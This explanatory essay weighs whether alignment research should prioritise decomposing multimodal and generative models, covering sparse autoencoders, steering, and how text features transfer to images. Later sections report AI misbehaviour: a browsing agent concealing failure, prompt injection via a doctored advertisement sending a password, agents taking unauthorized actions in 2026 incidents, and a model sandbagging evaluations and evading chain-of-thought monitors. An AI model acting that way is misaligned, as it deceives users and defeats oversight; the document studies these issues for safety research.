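# Whether alignment research should give priority to decomposing multimodal and generative models

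## What it means to decompose a multimodal or generative model

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to explain a neural network's behavior in terms of its internal parts. A network turns its input into long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them through many layers before producing an output. Decomposition means splitting those activations into parts that a researcher can name and test. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) points out that the parts engineers built, such as single neurons, often don't correspond to any one function, though they are the obvious candidates. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) treats decomposition as the first step of reverse engineering, before describing each part and checking the description. It lists the thin theory behind current methods among the field's unsolved problems.

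Researchers have done most decomposition work on language models. Many current models also take in images, audio or video, and others produce them. Whether these models deserve the same effort depends partly on their design, which determines where images enter the model and what there is to decompose.

### Three designs

A vision-language model (VLM) is a language model that also accepts images. Usually, a vision encoder turns the image into a sequence of vectors, one per patch, and a projector maps those vectors into the language model's input space. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (An, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes such encoder-based designs as still dominant. In Gemma 3, an open model family from Google DeepMind, the 4-, 12- and 27-billion-parameter versions share one encoder of 417 million parameters, whose weights stay frozen while the language model trains (*Gemma 3 Technical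 Report*, 2025). Other developers integrate the parts more closely. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes training only the projector at first, then all the parts together on about a trillion tokens, with further stages after that. Qwen3-VL also feeds vectors from several depths of the encoder into the first three layers of the language model.

The alternative is to train one model on several kinds of input from the start. *More Than Seeing* (2026) defines this as training from scratch on interleaved images and text, with both using the same parameters throughout. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a 12-billion-parameter model of this kind. It has no vision encoder. Instead, one matrix multiplication with 35 million parameters feeds raw patches of 48 by 48 pixels into the language model, while the larger models in the family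 use a 550-million-parameter encoder. There is some reason to expect more such models, since *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models* (2025) found that models without a separate encoder performed better in every comparison at equal compute, though by a shrinking margin.

The word "native" doesn't reliably show which design a model has. Google DeepMind applies it to the whole Gemma 4 family, though most of those models have frozen encoders, and An and colleagues count Qwen3-VL as native too. It is more useful to ask whether the model has a separate encoder and whether the language model's weights changed during training on images.

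A diffusion model does a different job: it generates an image or video by removing noise over many steps. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) describes the idea as a process that gradually corrupts data into noise, paired with a learned process that runs the other way. In the common version that *Reinforce Adjoint Matching* (2026) sets out, a training image $X_0$ and random noise $\varepsilon$ mix according to

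$$X_t = (1-t)\,X_0 + t\,\varepsilon, \qquad 0 \le t \le 1.$$

At $t = 0.25$, the network's input is three parts image to one part noise. The network learns the direction from any such mixture toward a clean image. To generate an image, it starts from pure noise at $t = 1$ and takes small steps to $t = 0$. The same network runs at every step, so a component that matters in early steps may do something else in later ones, which complicates the use of tools built for text models.

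The field also includes models such as CLIP, which match images to captions and generate nothing. *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models* (2025) treats these models separately.

### One photograph, from pixels to a sentence

*Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models* (Yang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) lists the dimensions of the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3. When a user gives this model a photograph of a dog on a lawn, the software resizes the photograph to 896 by 896 pixels and cuts it into a 64-by-64 grid of 4,096 patches, each 14 by 14 pixels. The encoder then turns each patch into a vector. It is itself a transformer, the layered architecture behind language models, so patches exchange information as they pass through it, and the vector for a patch of fur can come to carry information about the dog around it.

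*Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes the next step, compression. The model averages neighbouring vectors until a 16 by 16 grid remains, and the projector then maps each of these 256 vectors to the language model's width of 2,560 numbers. Each vector now represents a square of 56 by 56 pixels.

From here on, the language model handles the 256 image vectors much as it handles words. It splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each a vector. The image vectors go into the same sequence, next to a prompt such as "Describe this picture". *A failure of Imagination* (2026) says of a related Qwen model that the patch vectors go into the context like the embedding of any other token. The one exception in Gemma 3 is that image tokens can draw on each other in both directions, while a text token draws only on what came before it.

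Each position in the sequence has a residual stream, a vector that each of the 34 layers reads and adds to. After the last layer, the model uses the vector at the final position to compute a score for each of about 262,000 vocabulary entries. It picks a likely entry, appends it to the sequence, and runs again until it has written "A dog is lying on the grass."

A researcher could therefore decompose this model's activations in two places. Those inside the vision encoder represent only pictures. In the language model's residual stream, pictures and text share one space, so researchers can at least try tools built for text. The Gemma 4 model without an encoder has only the residual stream to decompose.

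### Features and sparse autoencoders

A feature is a direction in a model's activation space that represents one concept. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), a study of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, bases this idea on two hypotheses. The first is that networks represent concepts as directions. The second, superposition, is that they represent more concepts than they have dimensions. A space of 2,560 dimensions can hold only 2,560 directions at exact right angles to each other, but it can hold many more at nearly right angles, and the slight overlap does little harm as long as few concepts are present at once.

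If that is right, reading off the raw coordinates will not recover the concepts. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train to rebuild activations from a few features out of a large set, the dictionary. For an activation vector $x$, the rebuilt version is

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(x)\, d_i, \qquad f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + c_i).$$

Here $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, and $f_i(x)$ is its activation, meaning how strongly the feature is present. ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so a feature is either absent or present to some positive degree. Training adjusts the weights $w_i$, the directions $d_i$ and the offsets $b$ and $c_i$ to make a loss as small as possible. Templeton and colleagues used

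$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\, \lVert d_i \rVert,$$

averaged over many activations. The squared error punishes a bad reconstruction. The sparsity penalty punishes total activation and so drives most features to zero, and the number $\lambda$ sets the exchange rate between the two. (Without the factor $\lVert d_i \rVert$, the network could dodge the penalty by shrinking its activations and stretching its directions.) In a newer version, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, replace the second term with a plain count of active features, $\lambda \lVert f(x) \rVert_0$. Their dictionaries cover every layer of the Gemma 3 language models, including the one that has just described the dog, but they trained them on text.

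A toy case shows the trade-off. Suppose activations had only three numbers, and the vector for one patch of the photograph were $x = (2.56,\ 3.08,\ 1.50)$. Suppose also that the dictionary held a "dog" direction, $(0.6,\ 0.8,\ 0)$, and a "grass" direction, $(0,\ 0,\ 1)$, with no offset. The SAE finds activations of 4 and 1.5:

$$x = 4 \times \text{dog} + 1.5 \times \text{grass} + \text{error} = (2.40,\ 3.20,\ 1.50) + (0.16,\ -0.12,\ 0).$$

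The squared error is 0.04. With a penalty of 0.1 for each of the two active features, the loss is 0.24. A third feature could remove the error completely, but the loss would then be 0.30, so training leaves the error in place. If the penalty were 0.01, adding the third feature would lower the loss from 0.06 to 0.03. The number of parts found in the patch therefore depends partly on a penalty that the researcher chose.

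How finely an SAE divides a concept also depends on the size of its dictionary. Templeton and colleagues found one San Francisco feature in a dictionary of about a million features, two in one of four million, and eleven finer ones in one of 34 million. The SAE produces only numbered directions, and a person or another model adds labels such as "dog" afterwards.

Real decompositions are also much messier than this one. In Claude 3 Sonnet, an average token activated fewer than 300 features, and the reconstruction captured at least 65 per cent of the variance, leaving an error too large to ignore. The largest dictionary had features for only about 60 per cent of London's boroughs, although the model could list them all, so a missing feature is weak evidence of missing knowledge. Images may be even harder to decompose. *Prisma* (Joseph, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) reports 500 or more active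 features per patch in a CLIP encoder, compared with 12 to 74 per token in the small language model GPT-2. The paper suggests several explanations, including that this encoder divides an image into only about 50 patches, so each contains more information, but it leaves the question open.

### Two tests of a feature

Suppose a researcher has labelled a feature "dog". The label makes two predictions, and Templeton and colleagues test both kinds.

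A feature's label implies that the feature fires on the right inputs. To test this, "Scaling Monosemanticity" used a second model, Claude 3 Opus, to grade about a thousand activations of a feature labelled "Golden Gate Bridge". Where the feature fired strongly, the text was almost always about the bridge, while weaker activations included other landmarks. It was harder to measure whether the feature fires every time the concept appears. This matters more for anyone who hopes to use features as an alarm, because an alarm with no false positives can still miss most of the cases it is meant to detect.

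The other prediction is that the feature influences behaviour, and steering tests it. Steering means adding or subtracting a direction in the activations to change what a model does:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha\, d_i,$$

where $h$ is the activation vector and $\alpha$ sets the strength. Choosing $\alpha$ so that the feature lands on a fixed value is known as clamping. In the toy case, clamping "dog" to zero means subtracting 4 times its direction, which leaves $(0.16,\ -0.12,\ 1.50)$: the grass and the error. If the caption loses its dog and keeps its lawn, the label has earned some trust. When Templeton and colleagues clamped the bridge feature to ten times its highest natural value, Claude began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. That is striking evidence that the direction can drive behaviour. It is weaker evidence about what the feature does at ordinary strength.

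The two tests sometimes disagree on images. In *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries on the vision encoders of Gemma 3 and another VLM, InternVL3, and compared two ways of explaining each feature. In the usual method, a model described what the five images that most activated the feature had in common. In the new method, steering, the researchers fed the encoder a blank white image, added the feature's direction at every position, and prompted the VLM to describe what it saw. For one feature, the top images suggested a bird perched among blossoms, while steering produced a tangle of thin branches. Birds sit on branches, so the top images could not separate the two. Among the 300 features on which the methods' scores differed most, a version of the top-image method that highlighted active regions with a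 heatmap mislabeled a background as an animal 125 times for each encoder, while steering never did.

That sample came from the worst disagreements, so we can't use it to estimate an error rate for whole dictionaries, and steering did worse on most other measures. One test measured how often an image generated from a description activated the feature more than a random photograph did. For Gemma 3, the rate was about 68 per cent for steering's descriptions and 79 per cent for the heatmap descriptions. Using both kinds of evidence together raised it to 84 per cent, which is a fair argument for never relying on one test alone.

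### Alignment, robustness and content moderation

A feature that passes both tests shows only that a model represents a concept and can act on it. Templeton and colleagues, who found features for lying and power-seeking, warn that knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different. Their list of potentially safety-relevant features also includes dangerous content and security vulnerabilities in code. The list is reasonable, but it mixes aims that researchers need to keep apart when they argue over priorities.

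Alignment concerns whether a system pursues what its developers and users intend. Robustness to hostile inputs concerns whether an outsider can make the system misbehave by crafting what it sees or reads. Content moderation means preventing a system from producing or spreading prohibited material. Google DeepMind's policies for Gemma 4, for instance, cover child sexual abuse material, dangerous instructions, sexually explicit content, hate speech and harassment.

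If a vision-language model that operates a web browser from screenshots fails at a task and hides the failure from its user, that is an alignment problem. If a doctored advertisement on the page gets it to send a password, it lacks robustness. If it writes a harassing caption because its user asked for one, moderation has failed. An interpretability researcher would look for signs of concealment in the model's reasoning in the first case, activations that indicate a tampered image in the second, and a feature for the forbidden subject in the third. *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models* mentions the second use under attack detection. Getting better at finding features for forbidden subjects won't necessarily help researchers detect concealment.

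The line between content moderation and alignment is blurry. Developers intend their systems to refuse harassing requests, so under a broad enough definition of alignment, every moderation failure is an alignment failure. But that definition would also make nearly all safety work alignment research, and there would be little point in asking what alignment research should prioritize.

### Eventual importance and present priority

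The claim that decomposing these models will matter eventually is also different from the claim that the next researcher should work on it. The first is a forecast. It might rest on the expectation that powerful systems will read screens, watch video and control machines, and it can be true even if nobody should start work for years. Judging the second means comparing what one more person would add here with what the same person would add elsewhere. That depends on how many people are already at work, whether text-based tools will carry over with little extra effort, and what would be lost by waiting.

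The case for this work also depends on how quickly it becomes outdated. A dictionary for Gemma 3's frozen encoder works for three sizes of model at once. But Gemma 4 uses different encoders, so the dictionary would need retraining for most of the new family, and the 12-billion-parameter version has no encoder to train one on. Methods last longer than dictionaries, which favours developing techniques over cataloguing any one model. However, Joseph and colleagues attribute part of the lag in vision interpretability to a shortage of tools and ready-trained dictionaries, and a single researcher can make an unusual difference where that shortage is the obstacle. Someone could therefore accept every forecast about image-reading agents and still assign the next recruit to text, or doubt the forecasts and still think the field has so few researchers that adding one is a worthwhile precaution.

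## The arguments for priority and for staying with language

### Joseph's case for building the field

In March 2024 Sonia Joseph, a PhD student at the Montreal AI institute Mila, argued that interpretability researchers needed to build up their field beyond language. Her post, *Laying the Foundations for Vision and Multimodal Mechanistic Interpretability & Open Problems* (Joseph and Nanda, 2024), introduced the Prisma software library and was a collaboration with Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind. Developers had recently released the video generator Sora and the multimodal models Gemini and Claude 3, and Joseph expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what people can, to be multimodal too. Language interpretability already had concepts, papers and a thriving community, while research on other modalities lagged. She concluded that building the field for those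 modalities was "crucial for safety and alignment".

Her premises have held up fairly well. Many leading models now take in images, and a year after her post, *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability* still found a "substantial gap" between researchers' understanding of language models and of multimodal ones. But the case for closing that gap now also depends on the premise that tools built for language models won't carry over easily.

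Joseph and Nanda answer "yes and no" to the question of whether multimodal interpretability is really so different, and their post contains evidence for both answers. Several standard techniques worked on vision transformers almost unchanged. Joseph took a network that sorts images into 1,000 categories and applied its final classification step to every patch separately, at each layer, a technique language researchers call the logit lens. In a photograph of a cat sitting in a toilet, this labeled the cat patches as cat and the toilet patches as toilet, although the network had learned to give only one label per picture. In another test, she replaced the output of a single attention head, one of the components that move information between positions, and the prediction changed from tabby cat to Border collie.

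Other techniques failed on vision models. Patches in the usual vision transformer draw on each other in both directions, which can make it harder than in text to trace where a result came from. Vision also has no equivalent of a language model's fixed vocabulary. A yellow patch on a goldfinch might stand for "yellow", "wing", "goldfinch", "bird" or "animal". The 1,000 image categories are a poor substitute. For example, the same network labelled a group of children "abaya". Joseph expected diffusion models, with their repeated denoising, to require a larger conceptual leap.

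These results slightly weaken her conclusion, because the more readily the techniques carry over, the less would be lost by starting late. They also come from image classifiers with no language model attached, so they provide little evidence about the residual stream of a vision-language model, where the model computes its text or actions. They give stronger support to the claim that shared tools make it easier to begin. At least one contributor later used the library for safety-related work. *Open-Source Multimodal SAEs* (2025) describes an investigation of adversarial attacks, which concerns robustness rather than a model's aims.

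### The comparison to fusion power

A critic in the comments objected to the word "crucial", arguing that it was odd to treat branching out as urgent when nobody had yet done anything really useful with mechanistic interpretability in any domain. The critic compared the situation to fusion power. The world will eventually need fusion plants in many countries, but it would be strange to conclude that researchers studying how to build them in the United States must also study how to build them elsewhere, when nobody has yet shown that the technology works at all.

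The critic accepted that researchers would eventually have to handle other modalities, and should probably check that these pose no serious extra obstacles. But the critic argued that, unless there was some reason to expect a method that solved the problem for language to fail on vision, the main obstacle was basic feasibility, and spreading research across modalities did nothing to remove it.

Another commenter replied that the purpose of interpretability is to demystify how models work, and that it had already explained in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. The critic doubted that it had, and proposed a stricter standard, that a useful method should do something specific better than existing methods, at least in a test bed. The critic thought interpretability in a loose sense often met this standard, but mechanistic interpretability basically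 never did. A sceptic in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a published exchange, likewise objects that current work fails to explain much of models' performance, but grants that a field can start far from useful and become useful gradually. What interpretability has achieved in practice since then may change both verdicts.

The comparison to fusion has a weakness. Physics is the same in every country, so a reactor design that works in one will work in another. Modalities differ, and the dispute is over whether those differences matter. For instance, Joseph and colleagues later reported a high number of active features per patch in a CLIP encoder, which might mean that sparse decomposition works less well on images. Still, the critic asked for a reason to expect failure, and a list of differences doesn't quite provide one. Two-way attention breaks particular techniques for tracing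 information, but it doesn't obviously stop researchers from splitting activations into features.

The lack of a working method also does not show that language is the best place to look for one. Another commenter thought image models might make easier test cases. If feasibility is the main obstacle, researchers should work on whichever models let them demonstrate it soonest, which could be any kind of model.

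The two sides disagreed less by the end of the exchange. The critic had twice called work on other modalities a reasonable diversification bet, and Joseph replied that she mostly agreed and that the comment might change how she presented the project. She conceded little more than emphasis, since elsewhere in the thread she suggested that non-language models might be the more general case. In an earlier list of open problems, Nanda had himself guessed that marginal effort should go to language models if all else was equal, though he also wanted the field to pursue a variety of research. Everyone named here would therefore support some work on other modalities, but none of them said how much.

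### A rough estimate

A crude calculation helps to locate what is left of the disagreement. Let $s$ be the share of serious AI risk that enters or resides outside text. Let $m$ be the part of that share which text-based tools would miss, and let $r$ be the chance that decomposition would reveal what they missed. Then the share of all risk that this work could bring to light is

$$V = s \times m \times r.$$

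The numbers below are invented. They represent an advocate who takes the image route seriously and a sceptic who doesn't.

| | Advocate | Sceptic | Advocate ÷ sceptic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of risk outside text ($s$) | 0.3 | 0.05 | 6 |
| Part that text tools miss ($m$) | 0.7 | 0.2 | 3.5 |
| Chance that decomposition reveals it ($r$) | 0.2 | 0.05 | 4 |
| Product ($V$) | 0.042 | 0.0005 | 84 |

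The advocate thinks the work could reveal about 4 per cent of all the risk, and the sceptic thinks it could reveal 0.05 per cent, an 84-fold gap. They disagree most about how much risk lies outside text, but agreeing on that would still leave a 14-fold gap. Agreeing on what text tools miss would leave a 24-fold gap, and agreeing on the chance of success would leave a 21-fold one. None of the three disagreements is extreme, but together they produce a huge gap because they all point the same way and they multiply.

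Of the three, the part that text tools miss is probably the easiest to measure, because a researcher can run a text-trained tool on images and count its failures. Estimating the share of risk outside text requires forecasts about systems that don't exist yet. The chance of success is easy to overestimate, since it applies only to problems that text tools have already missed. If those problems are subtle, finding features for dogs and bridges is little evidence that researchers will find them too.

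Even a large value of $V$ wouldn't settle the question of priority. Revealing a problem doesn't fix it, and the work takes money and people. $V$ also has to be compared with an estimate for decomposing text. A comparable product is the share of risk in text, times the part of that risk that other methods miss, times the chance that decomposition reveals it. Suppose the advocate and the sceptic both put the part that other methods miss at 0.5 and think decomposition works equally well on text and images. The advocate then gets $0.7 \times 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.07$, and the sceptic gets $0.95 \times 0.5 \times 0.05 \approx 0.024$. So even the advocate expects more in total from decomposing text.

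A new recruit, however, should consider what one more person would contribute rather than the total. Suppose that contribution is inversely proportional to the number of people already working on a problem. The advocate's estimate for text is about 1.7 times the estimate for images, so they would send the recruit to images once text had more than about 1.7 times as many researchers. The sceptic's estimate for text is 47.5 times the one for images, so they would wait until text had more than 47.5 times as many. If text had ten times as many researchers, the two would give opposite advice, though each would be reasoning correctly from their own estimates.

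The chance of success appears on both sides of this comparison and cancels out, which limits what the fusion argument can establish. If decomposition has a poor chance of working anywhere, the recruit has a reason to leave interpretability for another kind of safety research, but no reason yet to prefer text. The critic could fairly respond that once a method works on text, others can try it on images with little extra work. That reply gives extra weight to whichever domain will produce a working method first.

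### The case for language first

Most researchers already work on language, but a stronger reason to stay with it is that current agents plan, use tools and state their reasoning in text. If a doctored advertisement tricks a web-browsing agent into sending off a password, the deception enters as pixels, but the agent still writes its plan, its command and its report to the user in words. Someone watching the text has a chance to catch the action, whatever caused it, because an image can't do much harm through such an agent without eventually changing what it writes.

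The behaviours that worry alignment researchers most also seem to depend mainly on the language side of a model. To conceal a failure, a model has to represent what happened, represent what the user believes, and produce a statement that keeps the user's belief from matching what happened. A vision encoder is unlikely to do this. In the largest Gemma 3 model, the encoder is only about 1.5 per cent the size of the language model, and because it is frozen, the model can't acquire aims in training through changes to it. This argument is weaker for Qwen3-VL, whose developers trained all the parts together. But if a model has no separate encoder, work on text already gives researchers a starting point for studying its residual stream.

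Ordinary training also competes with decomposition as a defense against attacks delivered through images. One such attack is prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material the model will read, such as a web page. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, its newest broadly released model, reports that Astra is significantly more robust to prompt injections than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also tested Astra in realistic browsing and office environments and found it significantly less likely to take destructive or unauthorized actions. The overview doesn't separate injections in text from injections in images, so it doesn't show how well Astra resists the latter. But it attributes Astra's greater robustness to jailbreaks to new training techniques, and estimates of the value of vision features should exclude whatever ordinary training would have achieved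 without them.

The argument establishes that harm passes through text, but not that the cause will be visible there. A command to submit a form looks the same whether the model issued it in response to the user or to an advertisement, so a monitor that sees only the command may let it through. To find out why the model issued it, a researcher may have to look at the positions that hold the image.

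Even then, text-trained tools might be enough. By the time the model writes its command, information from the image has reached the text positions, where a researcher can look for it with a dictionary trained on text. Special tools for images are worth building only if the decisive information takes a form that such a dictionary misses. Much of the dispute therefore depends on $m$, on which the advocate and sceptic differ least. The argument from text doesn't apply to systems that don't plan or act in words, such as some robots and video models.

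### What the incidents of 2026 suggest

During 2026, AI developers disclosed several cases in which their agents took unauthorized actions, including intrusions into other organizations' systems during security tests. None of the published reports appears to name an image or a sound as the cause, though one might expect some to do so if images were already a major source of dangerous behaviour. The public accounts describe agents working through code, network connections and written messages. The explanations include badly configured test environments, gaps in containment, and agents trying to work out how a test would score them.

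This is respectable evidence against the advocate's figure, but it is far from decisive. Suppose, for simplicity, that there had been five independent incidents, each with the same chance of starting outside text. If that chance were 0.3, as the advocate estimates, the probability that none started outside text would be $0.7^5$, or about 17 per cent. If it were 0.05, as the sceptic estimates, the probability would be $0.95^5$, or about 77 per cent. The observation would then be about four and a half times as likely if the sceptic were right.

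The real incidents are weaker evidence than this because they weren't independent or a fair sample of what agents do. Security tests consist largely of code and commands. If the agents in a test received no images, the advocate and the sceptic would both have predicted that no image would cause trouble, so the result can't favour either. Investigators also rely heavily on logs and written reasoning, so they are more likely to find a cause that left a trace in words. A year of accidents among agents that mostly operated screens, cameras or machines would be a much better test.

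Agents got into serious trouble through text, the channel that researchers have studied most. The incidents count against any claim advocates might make that text is well understood and the remaining danger lies elsewhere. Much work on text clearly remains, and for the near term I expect most people weighing the two cases to read the year as favouring language.

### When written reasoning becomes harder to monitor

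One argument for putting language first has weakened, though. Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act, and developers use monitors to check it for signs of misbehaviour. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than Sol's. Astra is better at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on evaluations without being detected, and it could sometimes get past OpenAI's internal monitors on certain sabotage tasks. The model card calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial", according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

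OpenAI notes that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade its monitors. It found no evidence that Astra hides reasoning inside seemingly unrelated text, which suggests that the risk of evasion may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning. It also considers Astra better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. This figure is hard to interpret alongside the other findings, because if the system that raised the flags relied on written reasoning, a model that reveals less of its reasoning would get fewer flags even if it behaved no better.

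The trend may continue for architectural reasons. Astra uses looped transformers, which pass activations through the same layers more than once, so a model can do more computation before it outputs any text. The safety experts whom Fortune (2026) interviewed feared that other companies would copy the technique and extend it until nobody could read a model's reasoning steps, though they didn't necessarily think it had made Astra's own reasoning harder to monitor. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the forecasting organization AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability.

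All this weakens the argument for staying with language because it is easy to read. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit alignment beyond the chain of thought, and decomposition is a candidate. But the reasoning that Astra leaves out of its text still takes place in the activations of a model processing language. The natural response is to look inside that model as it handles text, and a dictionary for a vision encoder would help little with that.

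In the estimate, worse monitoring raises the part of text-borne risk that other methods miss. It may also raise the part of image-borne risk that text tools miss, because an agent that used to write "the advertisement tells me to send the password" might stop writing it. If both rise in the same proportion, decomposition becomes more valuable for text and images alike, and their ranking does not change. Worse monitoring would be a reason to favour vision specifically if models began to carry out their unwritten reasoning in images or in the activations at image positions, which OpenAI's overview does not report.

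## Whether features learned from text also respond to images

Templeton and colleagues published the best-known evidence that text-based tools carry over to images in May 2024. They trained their dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet on text alone, yet the Golden Gate Bridge feature also fired on pictures of the bridge. Three other features, for brain science, transit infrastructure and tourist attractions, also fired on pictures that matched their labels. If this were typical, a good text dictionary would also work for images, and text tools would miss little of the risk that enters through pictures.

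These examples don't show how often the match fails. The researchers chose the four features for their clear meanings and cautioned that they don't represent the dictionaries as a whole. The activations that Claude 3 Opus graded for accuracy all came from text. Even in text, it was hard to count how often a feature failed to respond to its concept, because nobody has a good way to generate an unbiased sample of passages about a concept. As a basic check, the researchers gave the model the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the bridge in several languages, and the bridge feature was the most active each time. An equivalent test for images would show the model several hundred photographs of the bridge, some in fog or from odd angles, and count how often the feature failed to respond.

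Claude 3 Sonnet is proprietary, so outside researchers couldn't run that count. They used small open models instead, where they could control how images were fed into the model.

### Image vectors in a frozen language model

A team that included Joseph and Nanda ran the cleanest early test. In *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) joined a CLIP vision encoder to the 2-billion-parameter version of Google DeepMind's language model Gemma 2. They froze both and trained only a linear projector between them, first on 595,000 captioned images and then on 665,000 examples of questions and instructions about images. The resulting VLM was modest but working. It answered about 40 per cent of the questions in GQA, a test of visual reasoning, compared with 62 per cent for LLaVA-1.5, a larger model whose developers trained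 the language model as well as the projector.

Freezing the language model meant that the text dictionaries Google DeepMind had already published for every layer of Gemma 2 still fitted it exactly. If they failed on images, the cause couldn't be that the model had changed since they were trained.

At each of the 26 layers, the researchers measured reconstruction error and sparsity on the 256 vectors at the image positions. Reconstruction error is the squared error that SAE training reduces, averaged over those positions. Sparsity is the fraction of the dictionary's features that fire on an average image vector. The researchers also tested whether the features' labels matched the image. They first discarded features that fired on more than 5 per cent of the images or more than 0.5 per cent of the original text, since such features rarely mean anything specific. They then took the three remaining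 features that fired most strongly anywhere in the image and asked GPT-4o whether any of their labels strongly matched something in the picture.

Each measure can detect failures that the others miss. A dictionary can often rebuild an unfamiliar vector fairly well by activating far too many features, which the sparsity measure would reveal. It could also rebuild the vector from a few features whose labels have nothing to do with the picture. For comparison, the team gave the same language model a text-only version of each example, with the relevant facts about the image written out.

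In the early layers, the dictionaries rebuilt the image vectors poorly and used too many features, and the labels rarely fitted the picture. All three measures then improved, levelling off at around layer 18. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that image vectors align with the model's language features only in its middle-to-late layers. One plausible reason is that training the projector rewards only correct answers, which the model can produce even if the image vectors don't resemble words when they enter it, as long as a later layer can interpret them.

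The label test is lenient. It counts a photograph of a dog stealing a sausage as a match if one of the three labels is "dog". A monitor would usually need to detect something more specific, so the test probably overstates how useful the dictionary would be for monitoring, even in the later layers.

### Readable after the model has finished with them

A text dictionary that works only in later layers would still be useful if the model relied on the image vectors there. Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025), in *Line of Sight*, give some reason to doubt this. They studied LLaVA-NeXT, a 7-billion-parameter VLM whose developers trained the language model on images as well. When the researchers set every image position to zero at an early layer, the model's descriptions fell apart. When they did the same after layer 12, the descriptions were about as coherent as before. By then, it seems,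 the model had copied what it needed from the image positions to the text positions. (Coherence is an imperfect measure here, since a model could describe the wrong picture fluently.)

LLaVA-NeXT and Venhoff and colleagues' model differ in size and training, so their layer numbers can't be compared directly. But if the same order holds within a single model, text dictionaries start to work on image vectors at about the point where the model no longer depends on those vectors.

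Rajaram and colleagues steered LLaVA-NeXT by averaging its activations over images of one category, subtracting the average for another, and adding the difference at every image position. This worked well. When steered toward "pizza", the model described a photograph of hay bales as a picnic, keeping the outdoor setting. They also tried directions derived from text, using either the vectors the model uses to output the category's name or its activations when it reads that name. Neither did better than a random direction. They suggest that text-like directions appear at the image positions too late to affect a caption.

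This result is evidence against the hope that one direction will mean "dog" wherever it appears in a model. It doesn't show that every text feature would fail, because these text directions were cruder than the features in a dictionary.

For monitoring, the text positions, where an agent writes its commands, may matter more than the image positions. Venhoff and colleagues sensibly excluded the text positions from their label test, because a question about a dog will activate a dog feature whether or not the picture contains one. Their findings therefore provide a lot of evidence about the positions where text tools do badly, but little about those where the tools would be most useful for monitoring.

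### Training images to fit a text dictionary

Late convergence isn't universal either. Kravets, Li and colleagues repeated the experiment with more models in *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* (ICML 2026). Image vectors again converged late in both the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2, but they never converged in Meta's LLaMA-3.1-8B. There, text dictionaries reconstructed the image vectors badly at every depth and used too many features, and the labels seldom matched the pictures. LLaMA is almost the same size as the larger Gemma, so size doesn't explain the difference.

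Their proposed remedy, VISTA, is to train the projector so that the image vectors fit the text dictionary from the start. To the usual loss for predicting the right words, $L_{\text{words}}$, they add the dictionary's reconstruction error:

$$L = L_{\text{words}} + \frac{1}{|M|} \sum_{l \in M} \lVert \mathrm{SAE}_l(v^l) - v^l \rVert^2 .$$

Here $v^l$ is an image vector at layer $l$, $\mathrm{SAE}_l(v^l)$ is the dictionary's reconstruction of it, and $M$ is the set of layers where the constraint applies, in practice the first five. The encoder, the language model and the dictionaries are all frozen, so the projector can lower this loss only by producing vectors that help the model answer and that a text dictionary can reconstruct.

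With the added term, image vectors matched text from the first layer onward in all three language models. The matching rate, which is much like Venhoff and colleagues' label test, is the share of images for which at least one of the three strongest features has a label that describes something in the picture. For the 2-billion-parameter Gemma with the DINOv2 encoder, this rate roughly tripled on average. It reached 0.63 on ordinary photographs and was 0.58 on 500 sketches, paintings, clip-art images and similar pictures. So even after training designed to make images readable, in more than a third of cases none of the three labels fitted.

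The constraint had mixed effects on performance. With DINOv2, the smaller Gemma's score on GQA fell from 43.5 to 42.1 per cent, while LLaMA's rose from 41.0 to 51.6. The larger Gemma with a CLIP encoder dropped from 49.6 to 44.2. Training took the equivalent of 200 to 290 hours on a single high-end graphics processor. Adapting the dictionaries to images would take much more computation. For the smallest Gemma alone, just relabelling the features would require about half a million requests to a language model.

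### The choice of encoder

A feature's label may name an object in the picture even when the feature fires most strongly somewhere else in it. Kravets and colleagues tested for this on 380 photographs with each of three encoders. They took the features whose labels named an object in the photograph and found the patch where each fired most strongly. The scores are the fraction of cases in which that patch lay within the box that human annotators had drawn around the object.

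| Encoder | Gemma 2, 2B | Gemma 2, 9B | LLaMA 3.1, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.201 | 0.642 | 0.261 |
| I-JEPA | 0.702 | 0.717 | 0.770 |
| DINOv2 | 0.927 | 0.918 | 0.913 |

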